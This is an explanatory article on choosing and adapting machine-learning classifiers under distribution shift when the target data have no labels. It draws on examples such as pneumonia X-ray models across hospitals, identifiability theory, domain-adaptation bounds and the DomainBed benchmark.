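# Choosing and adapting machine-learning models under distribution shift without labelled target data

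## What a validation set does, and what is missing when the target has no labels

Model selection means choosing one model from several candidates. It is hard under distribution shift, when the data a model is used on differ from its training data, and harder still when none of the new data are labelled. Without those labels, people rely on labelled data from elsewhere, scores computed from a model's own predictions, or a model that keeps adjusting itself as it runs.

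A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. Developers build it by fitting a model's parameters to examples for which people have supplied the correct classes, or labels. They also have to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that fitting does not determine, such as the learning rate, the number of training steps and the weight of each term in the loss (the quantity that training reduces). Training also produces a series of saved snapshots, or checkpoints, and there is usually more than one algorithm worth trying, so a project can easily end with hundreds of candidates.

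To choose among candidate models, developers split their labelled data. They fit the candidates on a training set, compare them on a validation set not used for fitting, and keep a test set for one final measurement. They need the test set because validation scores are noisy, and the best of many scores tends to be slightly too high by chance. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, split their chest X-ray data this way, with 70% of patients in the training set, 10% in the validation set and 20% in the test set. They cut the learning rate tenfold after each pass through the data that failed to improve the validation loss, and stopped training after three such passes.

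The justification is elementary statistics. Write $P$ for the distribution that produces inputs $x$ with labels $y$. The error rate of a model $f$ on $P$ is the expectation

$$R_P(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\mathbb{1}(f(x) \neq y)].$$

The share of mistakes on $n$ independent held-out examples from $P$ is an unbiased estimate of $R_P(f)$, the model's error rate on $P$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{R_P(f)(1-R_P(f))/n}$. For a model with 8% error and 1,000 examples, that is about 0.9 percentage points. The calculation doesn't depend on how the model works inside, so the method applies to any algorithm. If the model is used on data from another distribution, the validation score still converges on $R_P(f)$ rather than the error rate on the new data, however large the validation set is.

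### A pneumonia detector at a third hospital

Zech and colleagues found that a neural network for detecting pneumonia performed worse on X-rays from hospitals it had not been trained on. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana, and trained the network on pooled images from NIH and Mount Sinai. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the two training hospitals and 0.815 on the Indiana images (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885).

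The drop probably occurred because pneumonia was much more common at one site than at the others. Ordinary overfitting does not explain it, since both figures come from images the network had never seen. At Mount Sinai 34.2% of the images carried a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. Ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, with no other information, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the pooled test set. A network can do the same, because it can learn to recognise the hospital from the image. When Zech and colleagues trained one to do so, it was right on 99.95% of NIH images. A metal token that technicians place beside the patient was one strong cue, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

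Within a single hospital that cue doesn't help, and there the jointly trained network scored only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). By comparison with those scores, the network hardly got worse in Indiana. The 0.931 did not measure how well it could tell sick patients from healthy ones at any one hospital.

In a follow-up experiment, Zech and colleagues drew cohorts of 20,000 patients, half from each training hospital, with the same overall rate of pneumonia, and varied only how the cases were divided between the two hospitals. When 5% of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the network had an internal AUC of 0.739 and an Indiana AUC of 0.732. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the internal AUC rose to 0.899 and the Indiana AUC fell to 0.641. Anyone choosing by the internal score would have picked the network that did worse in Indiana. The second network's drop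 from 0.899 internally to 0.641 in Indiana is not in doubt, but only 39 of the Indiana images show pneumonia and the two networks' Indiana confidence intervals overlap, so the reversal in ranking is likely rather than established.

That was a research model, but hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which the medical-records company Epic Systems released in 2018 to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 from studies at three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three outside studies and found an AUC of 0.65. Some of that gap may not be due to shift. A Michigan researcher quoted in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* pointed out that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, so Epic and the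 outside studies were partly measuring different things. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, still found differences between sites when they followed the revised model at four health systems, each of which had tuned it on its own past patients. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the score at which it caught 60% of sepsis cases was 14 at one system and 37 at another.

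Models do not always perform worse at a new site. Zech's single-hospital networks did about as well in Indiana as at the hospitals where they were trained, though this comparison rests on only 39 cases. *Domain Shift Analysis in Chest Radiographs Classification in a Veterans Healthcare Administration* found little loss when chest X-ray models moved from critical-care patients to US veterans, except for a few diagnoses and some variation by year. In the six radiology studies that *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* reviewed, performance was always lower on outside data, but the loss ranged from about one point of accuracy to 24 points of specificity (the share of healthy patients a model correctly clears). Scores from the original hospital do not predict how large the loss will be.

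### Source, target and the kinds of shift

A domain, in the definition that Liang, He and Tan (2023), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts*, use, is a joint distribution $p(x,y)$ over inputs and labels. The source domain $p_S$ is where the labelled training data come from. The target domain $p_T$ is where people will use the model. Distribution shift is any difference between the two. A joint distribution factors in two ways,

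$$p(x,y) = p(x)\,p(y|x) = p(y)\,p(x|y),$$

and the standard kinds of shift correspond to a change in one factor while its partner stays fixed.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes ($p_S(x) \neq p_T(x)$), but the probability of each label given the input stays the same ($p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$). For example, the second hospital might see older patients, but a given image would receive the same diagnosis at either hospital.

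Under label shift, the class frequencies change, $p_S(y) \neq p_T(y)$, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, $p_S(x|y) = p_T(x|y)$. For example, a bad winter might triple the share of patients with pneumonia without changing how pneumonia looks on an X-ray.

The meaning of the label can also change, so that $p_S(y|x) \neq p_T(y|x)$ even where $p(x)$ is unchanged. This is called concept shift. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) gives the example of news articles, which count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is. In medical data, the software that labelled the Mount Sinai X-rays marked a scan as positive even when the radiologist had only raised pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two hospitals applied.

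In a spurious correlation, a feature $a(x)$ of the input predicts the label in the source but not in the target, or predicts it in reverse, so $p_S(y|a) \neq p_T(y|a)$. The metal token, for example, was correlated with pneumonia only because of which patients each hospital treated. Spurious correlation can coexist with covariate shift. Suppose the lungs alone determine the diagnosis. Then $p(y|x)$ is identical at both hospitals, so the covariate-shift condition holds. But a network that relied on the token will still make errors on combinations of token and lung that were rare in its training data.

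Real shifts tend to be mixtures. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note this about covariate and label shift in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*. Between Mount Sinai and Indiana, nearly everything changed together: the scans went from mostly portable scans of inpatients to scans of outpatients, pneumonia became rare, and the labelling standard became stricter. One generally cannot tell from unlabelled images which of these changes has happened.

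Shift can also lower one measure of performance much more than another. *NeuroPlast*, a 2026 paper on medical image classification, describes a pneumonia classifier trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou. On an outside collection, its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5%, but its AUC was still 0.949. Its scores mostly ranked the images correctly, but the cut-off was wrong, and it classified 41% of the healthy patients as sick.

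### What data there is to work with

The options for handling distribution shift depend on what data is available. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) distinguishes domain generalisation, where developers have labelled data from several domains but no target data of any kind, from unsupervised domain adaptation, where they also have unlabelled target inputs during training. If privacy rules or a commercial licence make the source data unavailable, the user has only a trained model and unlabelled target inputs, a setting called source-free adaptation. In test-time adaptation, the model updates during use, from the same inputs it has to classify.

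| Setting | Source data at hand | Target data at hand |
|---|---|---|
| Domain generalisation | Labelled, usually from several domains | None |
| Unsupervised domain adaptation | Labelled | An unlabelled set, collected before training |
| Source-free adaptation | None, only the trained model | An unlabelled set, open to repeated passes |
| Test-time adaptation | Usually none, only the trained model | Unlabelled inputs that arrive during use |

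Definitions of test-time adaptation vary. Liang and colleagues count source-free adaptation as one kind of it, and some test-time methods keep summary statistics of the source data. The narrower sense in the table is more helpful here because the settings also differ in what they leave available for model selection. With labelled source data, a user can at least check that a candidate model still works on the source distribution. In test-time adaptation, the user has to fix the learning rate before the first target input arrives.

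In unsupervised domain adaptation, for example, algorithms typically minimise a sum $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adapt}}$, where the first term is the classification loss on labelled source data and the second penalises differences between the model's internal representations of source and target inputs. The hyperparameter $\lambda$ controls how strongly training aligns the two domains. The developer wants to choose $\lambda$ to lower target error, but cannot measure that error without target labels.

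### Oracle selection

Researchers who develop these methods, unlike the people who will use them, work with benchmark datasets that have target labels. They hide these labels from the algorithm but can still look at them when choosing hyperparameters. In oracle selection, they keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on labelled target data. This is appropriate for finding out whether any of the candidates is a good model.

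Accuracy under oracle selection, which uses target labels to choose a model, overstates what a user will get. In *How Far from Clinical Deployment*, Xiong, Gallée and colleagues (2026) trained more than 80,000 models for eleven transfers between medical imaging datasets and applied 13 validators, which are scores for selecting a model without target labels. They define the selection gap as the target accuracy of the oracle's choice minus that of the validator's choice. The gap averaged 6.4 points and reached 10.6, even though they used target labels to find the best validator for each transfer. A hospital without those labels would have to guess which validator to trust. *Towards Practical Algorithm Selection for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation in Medical Imaging* (Xiong, Gallée and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies, averaged over the classes, for two chest X-ray transfers. The oracle's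 choices averaged 86.7%, the choices of the paper's own label-free rule 81.7%, and the models with the lowest source error 76.3%.

Part of the oracle's lead is probably luck. In one brain-scan transfer, the target dataset has 391 scans, so with five-fold cross-validation each measurement uses only about 78. The checkpoint that scores best out of more than a thousand on 78 scans will look better than it is. The chest X-ray datasets are far larger, so luck can explain little of a ten-point gap there.

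Oracle selection also distorts comparisons between methods. *Towards Accurate Model Selection in Deep Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* points out that a result selected on target labels is not comparable with one selected on source labels, since the difference may come from the selection rather than the algorithm. In the same brain-scan transfer, for example, adaptation raised accuracy from 88.2% to 93.2% under oracle selection. Under selection by source error, it raised accuracy from 81.2% to 84.4%, which is still below the 88.2% that oracle selection gave without adaptation.

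Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark, and they ask researchers who report such results to say so and to limit their access to the target. They observe that without a limit, one could train on the target labels. In their own experiments, they let the oracle use the target labels 20 times per algorithm, once for each hyperparameter setting, and did not let it choose a checkpoint. The organisers of VisDA, a public challenge in which models trained on synthetic images must classify real ones, could not release the test labels, and the labels on the synthetic images were too remote from the task to be of much use for selection. As a compromise, they published a third labelled set, different from both domains, for model selection only.

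### Two candidates for a second hospital

Suppose a hospital has trained several classifiers to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays and has narrowed them down to two, A and B. On held-out images from that hospital, A is wrong 8% of the time and B 9.2%, and there are enough images that the difference is not noise.

A second hospital wants to use one of the two classifiers and supplies 1,000 X-rays without diagnoses. The classifiers agree on 800 of the X-rays and disagree on 200.

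With only two classes, exactly one of the candidates is right on each of those 200 images. On the other 800, both are right or both are wrong, so those images don't affect which candidate is more accurate. A radiologist who read the 200 could tell which candidate did better on this sample, but no radiologist has read them.

If the second hospital's images came from the same distribution as the first's, A would be the obvious choice, but they may not. A's 1.2-point advantage may come from a marker that appears only on the first hospital's films, in which case B, which ignores the marker, would lose no accuracy at the second hospital. Or A may be the better classifier at both hospitals. The second hospital must choose which model to deploy using only the two error rates from the first hospital and 1,000 unlabelled images.

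## What unlabelled target data can and cannot reveal

Without a single diagnosis, the second hospital can still work out how much the choice between A and B could matter. Suppose A is right on $k$ of the 200 X-rays where the classifiers disagree. B is then right on the other $200-k$, and on the remaining 800 the two score the same, so

$$\mathrm{acc}(A)-\mathrm{acc}(B)=\frac{k-(200-k)}{1000}=\frac{2k-200}{1000}.$$

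Since $k$ can be anything from 0 to 200, the gap lies between −20 and +20 percentage points. In general, if two binary classifiers, A and B, disagree on a share $d$ of the target inputs, and A is right on a share $q$ of those disagreements, the gap is $d(2q-1)$. Unlabelled images give $d$, which sets the width of the range. The sign of the gap depends on whether $q$ is above or below one half, which unlabelled images alone cannot determine.

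The 200 disagreements do show that at least one of the classifiers has lost accuracy, but the unlabelled images don't show which. Each disagreement is a mistake by A or by B, so the two classifiers' error rates at the second hospital add up to at least 20%. At the first hospital they added up to 17.2%. The 20% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so sampling noise probably doesn't explain the rise.

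The value of $q$ at the first hospital may not hold at the second. If A and B disagreed on 10% of the images at the first hospital, A's lead of 1.2 points there means that it was right on 56% of the disagreements. At the same rate, A would lead by 2.4 points at the second hospital. But if A's lead came from a marker that the second hospital uses differently, $q$ might be 40% there, and B would lead by 4 points.

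### Two worlds with the same inputs

Collecting more unlabelled X-rays would not help. In *When is Test-Time Adaptation Identifiable From Unlabeled Evidence?*, Jhawar and Wang (2026) give a small example with three types of input and two classifiers, the original model $f$ and an adapted version $g$. They compare two worlds in which the inputs have the same frequencies and only the chance that an input has label 1 differs.

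| Input | Share of inputs | $f$ predicts | $g$ predicts | Chance of label 1, first world | Chance of label 1, second world |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 45% | 1 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| $x_2$ | 25% | 0 | 1 | 67.5% | 31.5% |
| $x_3$ | 30% | 0 | 0 | 18.75% | 6.25% |

In the first world, $f$ has an error of 56.25% and $g$ has an error of 25%. In the second, $f$ has 21% and $g$ has 52.75%. Unlimited unlabelled inputs would determine the 45%, 25% and 30% exactly, but these are the same in both worlds. Any rule that uses only the inputs must therefore choose between $f$ and $g$ in the same way in both. If the two worlds are equally likely, the rule picks the worse classifier half the time and loses an average of at least 15.6 points of accuracy compared with always picking the better one.

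Two situations can also look alike because a rule summarises the inputs too coarsely. Suppose sick patients have higher readings on a test, and the average reading goes up. Every patient's reading may have risen, or more patients may be sick. Jhawar and Wang prove, for bell-shaped readings, that raising the cut-off with the average helps if all the readings rose but does harm if sickness became more common. The full distributions of readings differ between these two cases, so a rule that used more than the average might tell them apart.

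They found the same problem on benchmarks when choosing between leaving a model alone and using one of four test-time adaptation methods. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs, presenting the same images in two different orders changed the best choice in 157 of 270 pairs. On DomainNet-126, which has pictures in several visual styles, it changed in 33 of 36. Selection rules that ignore order can't respond to this. On CIFAR-100-C, a rule that tracked how the predictions changed over the stream came within 0.3 points of the oracle on average, compared with 1.2 for the best rule that ignored order. That advantage disappeared when the researchers randomised the deployments instead.

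### Assumptions that make accuracy identifiable

Labelled source data can break such ties only if something connects the source labels to the target labels. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) assumes that the source distribution $p_S(x,y)$ and the target input distribution $p_T(x)$ are fully known, so sample size is not a limitation. A quantity is identifiable if that knowledge, together with any assumptions made about the shift, determines its value. The paper proves that the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier is identifiable if and only if $p_T(y|x)$ is.

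The target error of every classifier can be determined if and only if $p_T(y|x)$ can be, given that $p_T(x)$ is known. Anyone who knows both distributions can compute the error of any classifier. But if two versions of $p_T(y|x)$ fit what is known, some classifier has a different error under each, and the available information can't show which is correct. Since $p_T(y|x)$ is also needed to build the best possible classifier for the target, estimating accuracy is in general as hard as finding that classifier. Without restrictions on the shift, $p_T(y|x)$ can be anything, so no estimator works for all shifts.

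Covariate shift fixes this by assumption. If $p_T(y|x)=p_S(y|x)$, the target error of a classifier $f$ is

$$R_T(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_T(x)}\big[\,p_S(y\neq f(x)\mid x)\,\big],$$

and both ingredients are known. The formula needs overlapping support, meaning that the source can produce every input that the target produces. For a kind of scan that the first hospital never takes, there is no $p_S(y|x)$ to carry over.

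Under label shift, the inputs within each class look the same as before, so the target inputs are a mixture of known distributions with unknown weights:

$$p_T(x)=\sum_y p_T(y)\,p_S(x|y).$$

One can solve for the weights $p_T(y)$ as long as no class distribution is a weighted sum of the others, and then get $p_T(y|x)$ from Bayes' rule. Under either assumption, importance weighting (counting some source examples more than others) turns the formula into an estimate.

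It is hard to know which assumption to make. Suppose half the patients at the source have pneumonia, and a shadow appears on the X-rays of 80% of patients with pneumonia and 20% of those without. At the target, 26% of X-rays show the shadow. Under label shift, the share of target patients with pneumonia, $\pi$, solves $0.8\pi+0.2(1-\pi)=0.26$, which gives 10%. Under covariate shift, patients with the shadow still have an 80% chance of pneumonia and those without it a 20% chance, so the share is $0.26\times0.8+0.74\times0.2=35.6\%$.

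A classifier that flags every shadow is wrong 20% of the time under both assumptions. The error of one that never flags anything equals the share of sick patients, which is 10% under label shift and 35.6% under covariate shift. So never flagging is better under label shift and flagging every shadow is better under covariate shift, even though the data are the same. Garg and colleagues use two overlapping bell curves to show that an estimation method that is correct under covariate shift can be wrong under label shift on identical data.

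Unlabelled data can sometimes rule out an assumption. If 90% of the target X-rays showed the shadow, label shift could not explain it, because no mix of sick and healthy patients gives more than 80%. A rate of 26%, though, is consistent with both explanations.

With finite samples, covariate shift helps less than the formula suggests. Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that covariate shift does not guarantee successful learning if only one of two further conditions holds: the source and target inputs are similar, or some available classifier has low error on both source and target. They also constructed pairs of tasks that look identical to the learner, but where reweighting the source examples to match the target greatly improves the result on one task and ruins it on the other. However, Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness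 of Domain Adaptation*, describe settings where unlabelled target inputs provably help, because they can make up most of the data the learner needs.

### A bound with one unmeasurable term

Instead of identifying the target error, one can try to limit it. The best-known result of this kind comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be a class of binary classifiers, such as all linear ones, and write $R_S(h)$ and $R_T(h)$ for the source and target error of a classifier $h$. Then for every $h$ in the class,

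$$R_T(h)\;\le\;R_S(h)+\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)+\lambda.$$

The source error $R_S(h)$ is what a validation set measures. The divergence $d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}$ compares how often classifiers disagree with each other in the two domains:

$$\tfrac12\,d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(S,T)=\sup_{h,h'\in\mathcal{H}}\big|\,p_S(h(x)\neq h'(x))-p_T(h(x)\neq h'(x))\,\big|.$$

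Counting disagreements doesn't require labels, so unlabelled samples from both domains are enough to estimate this term, with a correction that shrinks as the samples grow. If A and B disagree on 10% of images at the first hospital and 20% at the second, this pair shows that the term is at least 10 percentage points.

The remaining term, $\lambda$, is the smallest value of $R_S(h)+R_T(h)$ that any single classifier in the class achieves. Call the classifier that achieves it $h^*$. The proof only needs the fact that if $h$ is wrong on an input, then either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree:

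$$R_T(h)\le R_T(h^*)+p_T(h\neq h^*)\le R_T(h^*)+p_S(h\neq h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}\le R_T(h^*)+R_S(h)+R_S(h^*)+\tfrac12 d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}.$$

The terms with $h^*$ add up to $\lambda$.

A small $\lambda$ means that one classifier could do well on both the source and the target. $\lambda$ includes the target error of $h^*$, so measuring it requires target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that someone with enough labels to measure $\lambda$ accurately would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their experiments on Amazon reviews of clothes, books, DVDs, electronics and kitchenware, they treated $\lambda$ as negligible. That is plausible for reviews, since people use many of the same words of praise and complaint whatever the product, but less plausible for two hospitals that label pneumonia by different standards.

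The bound is also weak for model selection, because the divergence and $\lambda$ are the same for every classifier in $\mathcal{H}$, so it ranks candidates only by source error. A therefore ranks first whatever the second hospital's images look like. The bound is loose as well. With book or DVD reviews as the source and clothing reviews as the target, the estimated distance alone was well above one half.

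Algorithms that align the features of the two domains are designed to shrink the divergence, but they can raise $\lambda$. In an extreme case, half the patients at each hospital are sick, and the learned features put the first hospital's sick patients in the same place as the second hospital's healthy ones, and vice versa. The features match perfectly and the source error is zero, but every prediction at the second hospital is wrong. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet Des Combes et al., 2019) also gives a counterexample in which adaptation fails despite matched features and low source error.

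Recent work sharpens the bound without removing $\lambda$. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proves that

$$R_T(h)\le\lambda+\sup_{f\in\mathcal{H}}\big(p_T(h\neq f)-R_S(f)\big).$$

The second term needs only source labels and target inputs, and it can differ between candidates. If A and B are the whole class, it is $20-9.2=10.8$ points for A and $20-8=12$ for B. A again looks better, but only because its source error is lower, and $\lambda$ is still unknown. Stavropoulos notes that $\lambda$ is unavoidable in the worst case.

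### Two competing projections

The bound doesn't show when unlabelled data are worth collecting. *Beyond Discrepancy* (Bhattacharjee, Rittler and Chaudhuri, 2024) addresses this more directly, using examples in which a learner has to classify points in a plane. The learner is told that one coordinate is enough to classify both source and target correctly, but not whether it is the horizontal or the vertical one. Once it picks a coordinate, it gives each target point the label of the nearest source points along that coordinate. The vertical coordinate is the right one in all three of the paper's cases, which differ in what the learner needs to find that out.

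In the easiest case, the two source classes overlap along the horizontal coordinate, so source labels are enough to rule out using that coordinate alone.

In the next case, both coordinates separate the source classes perfectly. The target points' vertical values fall among the source's, but their horizontal values are far from any in the source. Unlabelled target points are enough to reject the horizontal coordinate, because the source has no examples with similar horizontal values to learn from.

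In the hardest case, both coordinates separate the source classes and place the target points close to source points, but they imply different labels for the target points. Nothing in the source data or the unlabelled target data then favours either coordinate, but a few target labels are enough to choose between them.

The pneumonia classifiers could be in either of the last two situations. Suppose A relies on the shape of a metal token and B on the lungs. If the second hospital uses token shapes that the first never used, the unlabelled images give a reason to distrust A. If both hospitals use the same tokens but for different groups of patients, the images give no such reason.

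Bhattacharjee and colleagues generalise from two coordinates to a whole set of feature maps, which are ways of transforming the input before classifying it. They assume that the set contains at least one good map. A good map keeps everything needed to classify the source, places each target point near source points, and gives nearby source and target points the same correct label. Under some technical conditions they then prove the following:

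- Labelled source data are enough if every map that keeps the source classifiable is good. If some such map is not good, any learner that succeeds on this target will fail on another problem whose source is almost identical.
- Adding unlabelled target data is enough if every map that keeps the source classifiable and places target points near source points is good. If some such map is not good, then for any learner there is another labelling of the same target inputs, consistent with the source and with the assumption, on which it keeps failing with some fixed probability however much data it gets.
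- With labelled target data, the learner can pick the map with the fewest target errors. The number of labels it needs depends on how complex the set of maps is and grows only logarithmically with the size of the source sample.

The few labels help so much because the learner already knows that the set contains a good map. *Rural Readiness* (2026) shows that without that kind of knowledge, when an adversary chooses the domains, a modest number of target labels does not reduce the amount of source data needed in the worst case. The labels start to help only when there are enough of them to learn the target task directly.

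### Refusing to answer, and stronger assumptions

*Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (2023) introduced a framework of the same name, in which an algorithm receives labelled source data and unlabelled target data, then either rejects the target or returns a classifier with a guarantee on its target error. The algorithm must accept when the source and target inputs have the same distribution. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave the first provably efficient algorithms of this kind for neural networks, with no assumption about the target inputs.

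Their guarantee still includes $\lambda$ because the acceptance test detects only changes in the inputs. If a hospital changes only its definition of pneumonia, the input distribution stays the same and the algorithm has to accept.

An algorithm could also refuse individual images instead of the whole target. Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) show in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* that an efficient method for either kind of refusal yields an efficient method for the other when the training distribution is unrestricted. They assume that the same unknown rule labels both domains, so $\lambda$ is zero. Even then, without assumptions about the training inputs, handling linear classifiers is as hard as a long-standing open problem in learning theory.

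The target can also be identifiable under broader assumptions about how it differs from the source, though the practitioner still has to supply one. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) extends label shift by letting an unknown function of the input rescale the distributions of all the classes. The target is still identifiable if that function comes from a suitable family, the class distributions are linearly independent and every class occurs in the target. *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation* (2026) uses several labelled source domains. If a small number of underlying factors account for how all the domains differ, and the target differs in the same ways, the target's labels are identifiable from its inputs.

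The limits also apply to classifiers that return a set of plausible labels. These classifiers use a threshold for each class, chosen so that the set includes the true label often enough. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, prove that even unlimited target inputs cannot determine these thresholds if the shift is unrestricted. Returning every label is always safe, but a rule that is safe under every possible shift without using target labels must return needlessly large sets under some of them. Han and colleagues note that this doesn't rule out guarantees under covariate shift, label shift or another stated link between the domains.

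### Choosing without a guarantee

Every rule that selects a model without target labels therefore assumes something about the shift. Picking A for its lower source error, for example, assumes that A is still right on more than half of the disagreements. The data the rule uses may contradict its assumption, as with the 90% of X-rays that showed a shadow, but they cannot confirm it. Evidence for the assumption has to come from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how the two hospitals take and label their images, or experience with earlier transfers.

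Choosing between models requires less information than estimating their accuracy. Jhawar and Wang prove that the unlabelled inputs determine a best choice exactly when the same choice is best under every joint distribution of inputs and labels that could have produced them. If A is better than B under every shift the hospital considers possible, the hospital doesn't need to know either model's accuracy or even which kind of shift has occurred. Ruling out a few possibilities may be enough to settle the choice. For instance, the hospital could mask the marker on the first hospital's labelled films and check whether A still performs better.

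The usual reply to the impossibility results is that real shifts are not worst cases. The proofs allow any labelling of the target inputs, including ones that would never occur in practice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues observe that many models work well on targets quite unlike their training data, and they describe divergence-based analyses as often overly pessimistic. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao (2025) average over the tasks a learner might meet instead of taking the worst case, so hard but rare shifts count for little. Assuming covariate shift, they measure how uncertain the target labels remain given the source labels and the target inputs, and prove that this uncertainty puts a lower bound on any learner's error. The bound is low when the plausible classifiers mostly agree on the target. But the average depends on how likely each task is,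 which again has to be known from outside the data.

The reply has experimental support. Garg and colleagues proposed average thresholded confidence, which estimates a model's accuracy from the model's own confidence. Its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods across corrupted images, re-collected datasets, new subpopulations and shifts from real applications. However, Garg and colleagues also proved that no estimator works for all shifts, and they say that theirs must fail on some. Zech and colleagues' tests of pneumonia networks in Indiana suggest that even ordinary shifts can be harmful.

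## Tuning on labelled data from the wrong distribution

The most common way to choose a model is to measure its accuracy on whatever labelled data exist. Suppose the developers of the pneumonia classifiers have no labels from the second hospital, but have labelled X-rays from four other hospitals instead of one. They can use those labels in several ways, each relying on a different assumption about how the second hospital relates to the other four.

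### Three ways to use labels from elsewhere

The simplest method is to use a training-domain validation set. The developers hold back part of the data from each hospital, pool the held-back parts, and keep the candidate with the highest accuracy on the pool. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that this assumes the training and target examples follow similar distributions. For choosing a model, it is enough that the candidates rank in the same order by accuracy on both distributions.

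In leave-one-domain-out cross-validation, the developers train four models at each hyperparameter setting, each on three of the four hospitals, and test each model on the hospital left out. They keep the setting with the highest average accuracy and use it to train a final model on all four hospitals. This assumes that the hospitals, including the new one, are drawn from a common distribution over hospitals, and that the aim is to do well on average over that distribution. The average accuracy is based on only four measurements, however many X-rays each hospital supplies, and each of the four models is trained on one hospital fewer than the final model.

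Developers can also tune on a different labelled dataset, choosing the hyperparameters that do best across its domains and reusing them on their own problem. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trace this suggestion to a 2020 paper by Krueger and colleagues and note that its validity depends on how related the two datasets are. The approach assumes that the same hyperparameter values, such as a learning rate or a penalty weight, suit the shifts in both datasets. Users of test-time adaptation can also tune this way.

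None of these rules uses target data, so the developers will send two hospitals the same model even if classifier A is better under one hospital's shift and B is better under the other's.

### DomainBed

In July 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared the first two rules with oracle selection using DomainBed, their test suite of nine training algorithms and seven image datasets, each dataset with three to six domains. They used each domain in turn as the target and trained on the others. For every algorithm and target they drew 20 random hyperparameter settings, and they repeated the study three times with new random choices, training 45,900 networks in all.

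One of the nine algorithms was plain training, or empirical risk minimisation, which minimises the average error over all the training domains. The other eight, including invariant risk minimisation, add something meant to help on new domains. The table gives target accuracy in percent from the July 2020 preprint, not the 2021 conference version. The column that leaves out the Colored MNIST dataset is recalculated from the preprint's figures.

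| Selection rule | Plain training, all seven datasets | Plain training, without Colored MNIST | Plain training, Colored MNIST only | Invariant risk minimisation, Colored MNIST only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 67.0 | 69.5 | 52.0 | 51.8 |
| Leave-one-domain-out | 63.8 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 36.3 |
| Oracle | 68.9 | 70.7 | 58.5 | 70.2 |

Whichever rule they used, no algorithm beat plain training's average by more than one point. On four standard datasets, their version of plain training also beat the best results they could find in earlier papers. They attributed this to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images), careful tuning and, on one dataset, more training data. They recommended that anyone who proposes an algorithm should specify how to choose its hyperparameters.

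### Colored MNIST

Colored MNIST accounts for most of the difference between the rules, and it is simple enough to show why. The images are handwritten digits, and the label records whether the digit is below five. The dataset's designers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that reads every digit perfectly is right 75% of the time. They also coloured each digit red or blue. Guessing the label from the colour, always in the same way, is right 90% of the time in the first domain, 80% in the second and only 10% in the third. (An appendix to the preprint implies 70% for the second domain, but the results tables imply 80%.)

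Suppose the third domain is the target. Across the two training domains, a network that uses colour is right 85% of the time and one that uses shape is right 75% of the time, so the colour network scores ten points higher on a validation set drawn from those domains. On the target, the colour network scores 10%, while the shape network still scores 75%.

Invariant risk minimisation was designed for this situation. It looks for features on which the same final classifier is best in every training domain. Shape qualifies because it is equally reliable in both domains, whereas colour predicts the label correctly 90% of the time in one and 80% in the other. A penalty weight controls how strongly training enforces this invariance. But a weight high enough to make the network stop using colour also lowers validation accuracy by ten points, so choosing settings by validation accuracy favours those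 where the penalty has little effect.

The results match this account. With the third domain as the target, invariant risk minimisation scored 10.1% under training-domain validation and 65.2% under oracle selection, while plain training scored 10.0% and 30.0%. With either of the other domains as the target, both algorithms scored about 72% or 73% under both selection methods. In those cases, colour predicts the label in opposite directions in the two training domains, so plain training already favours shape.

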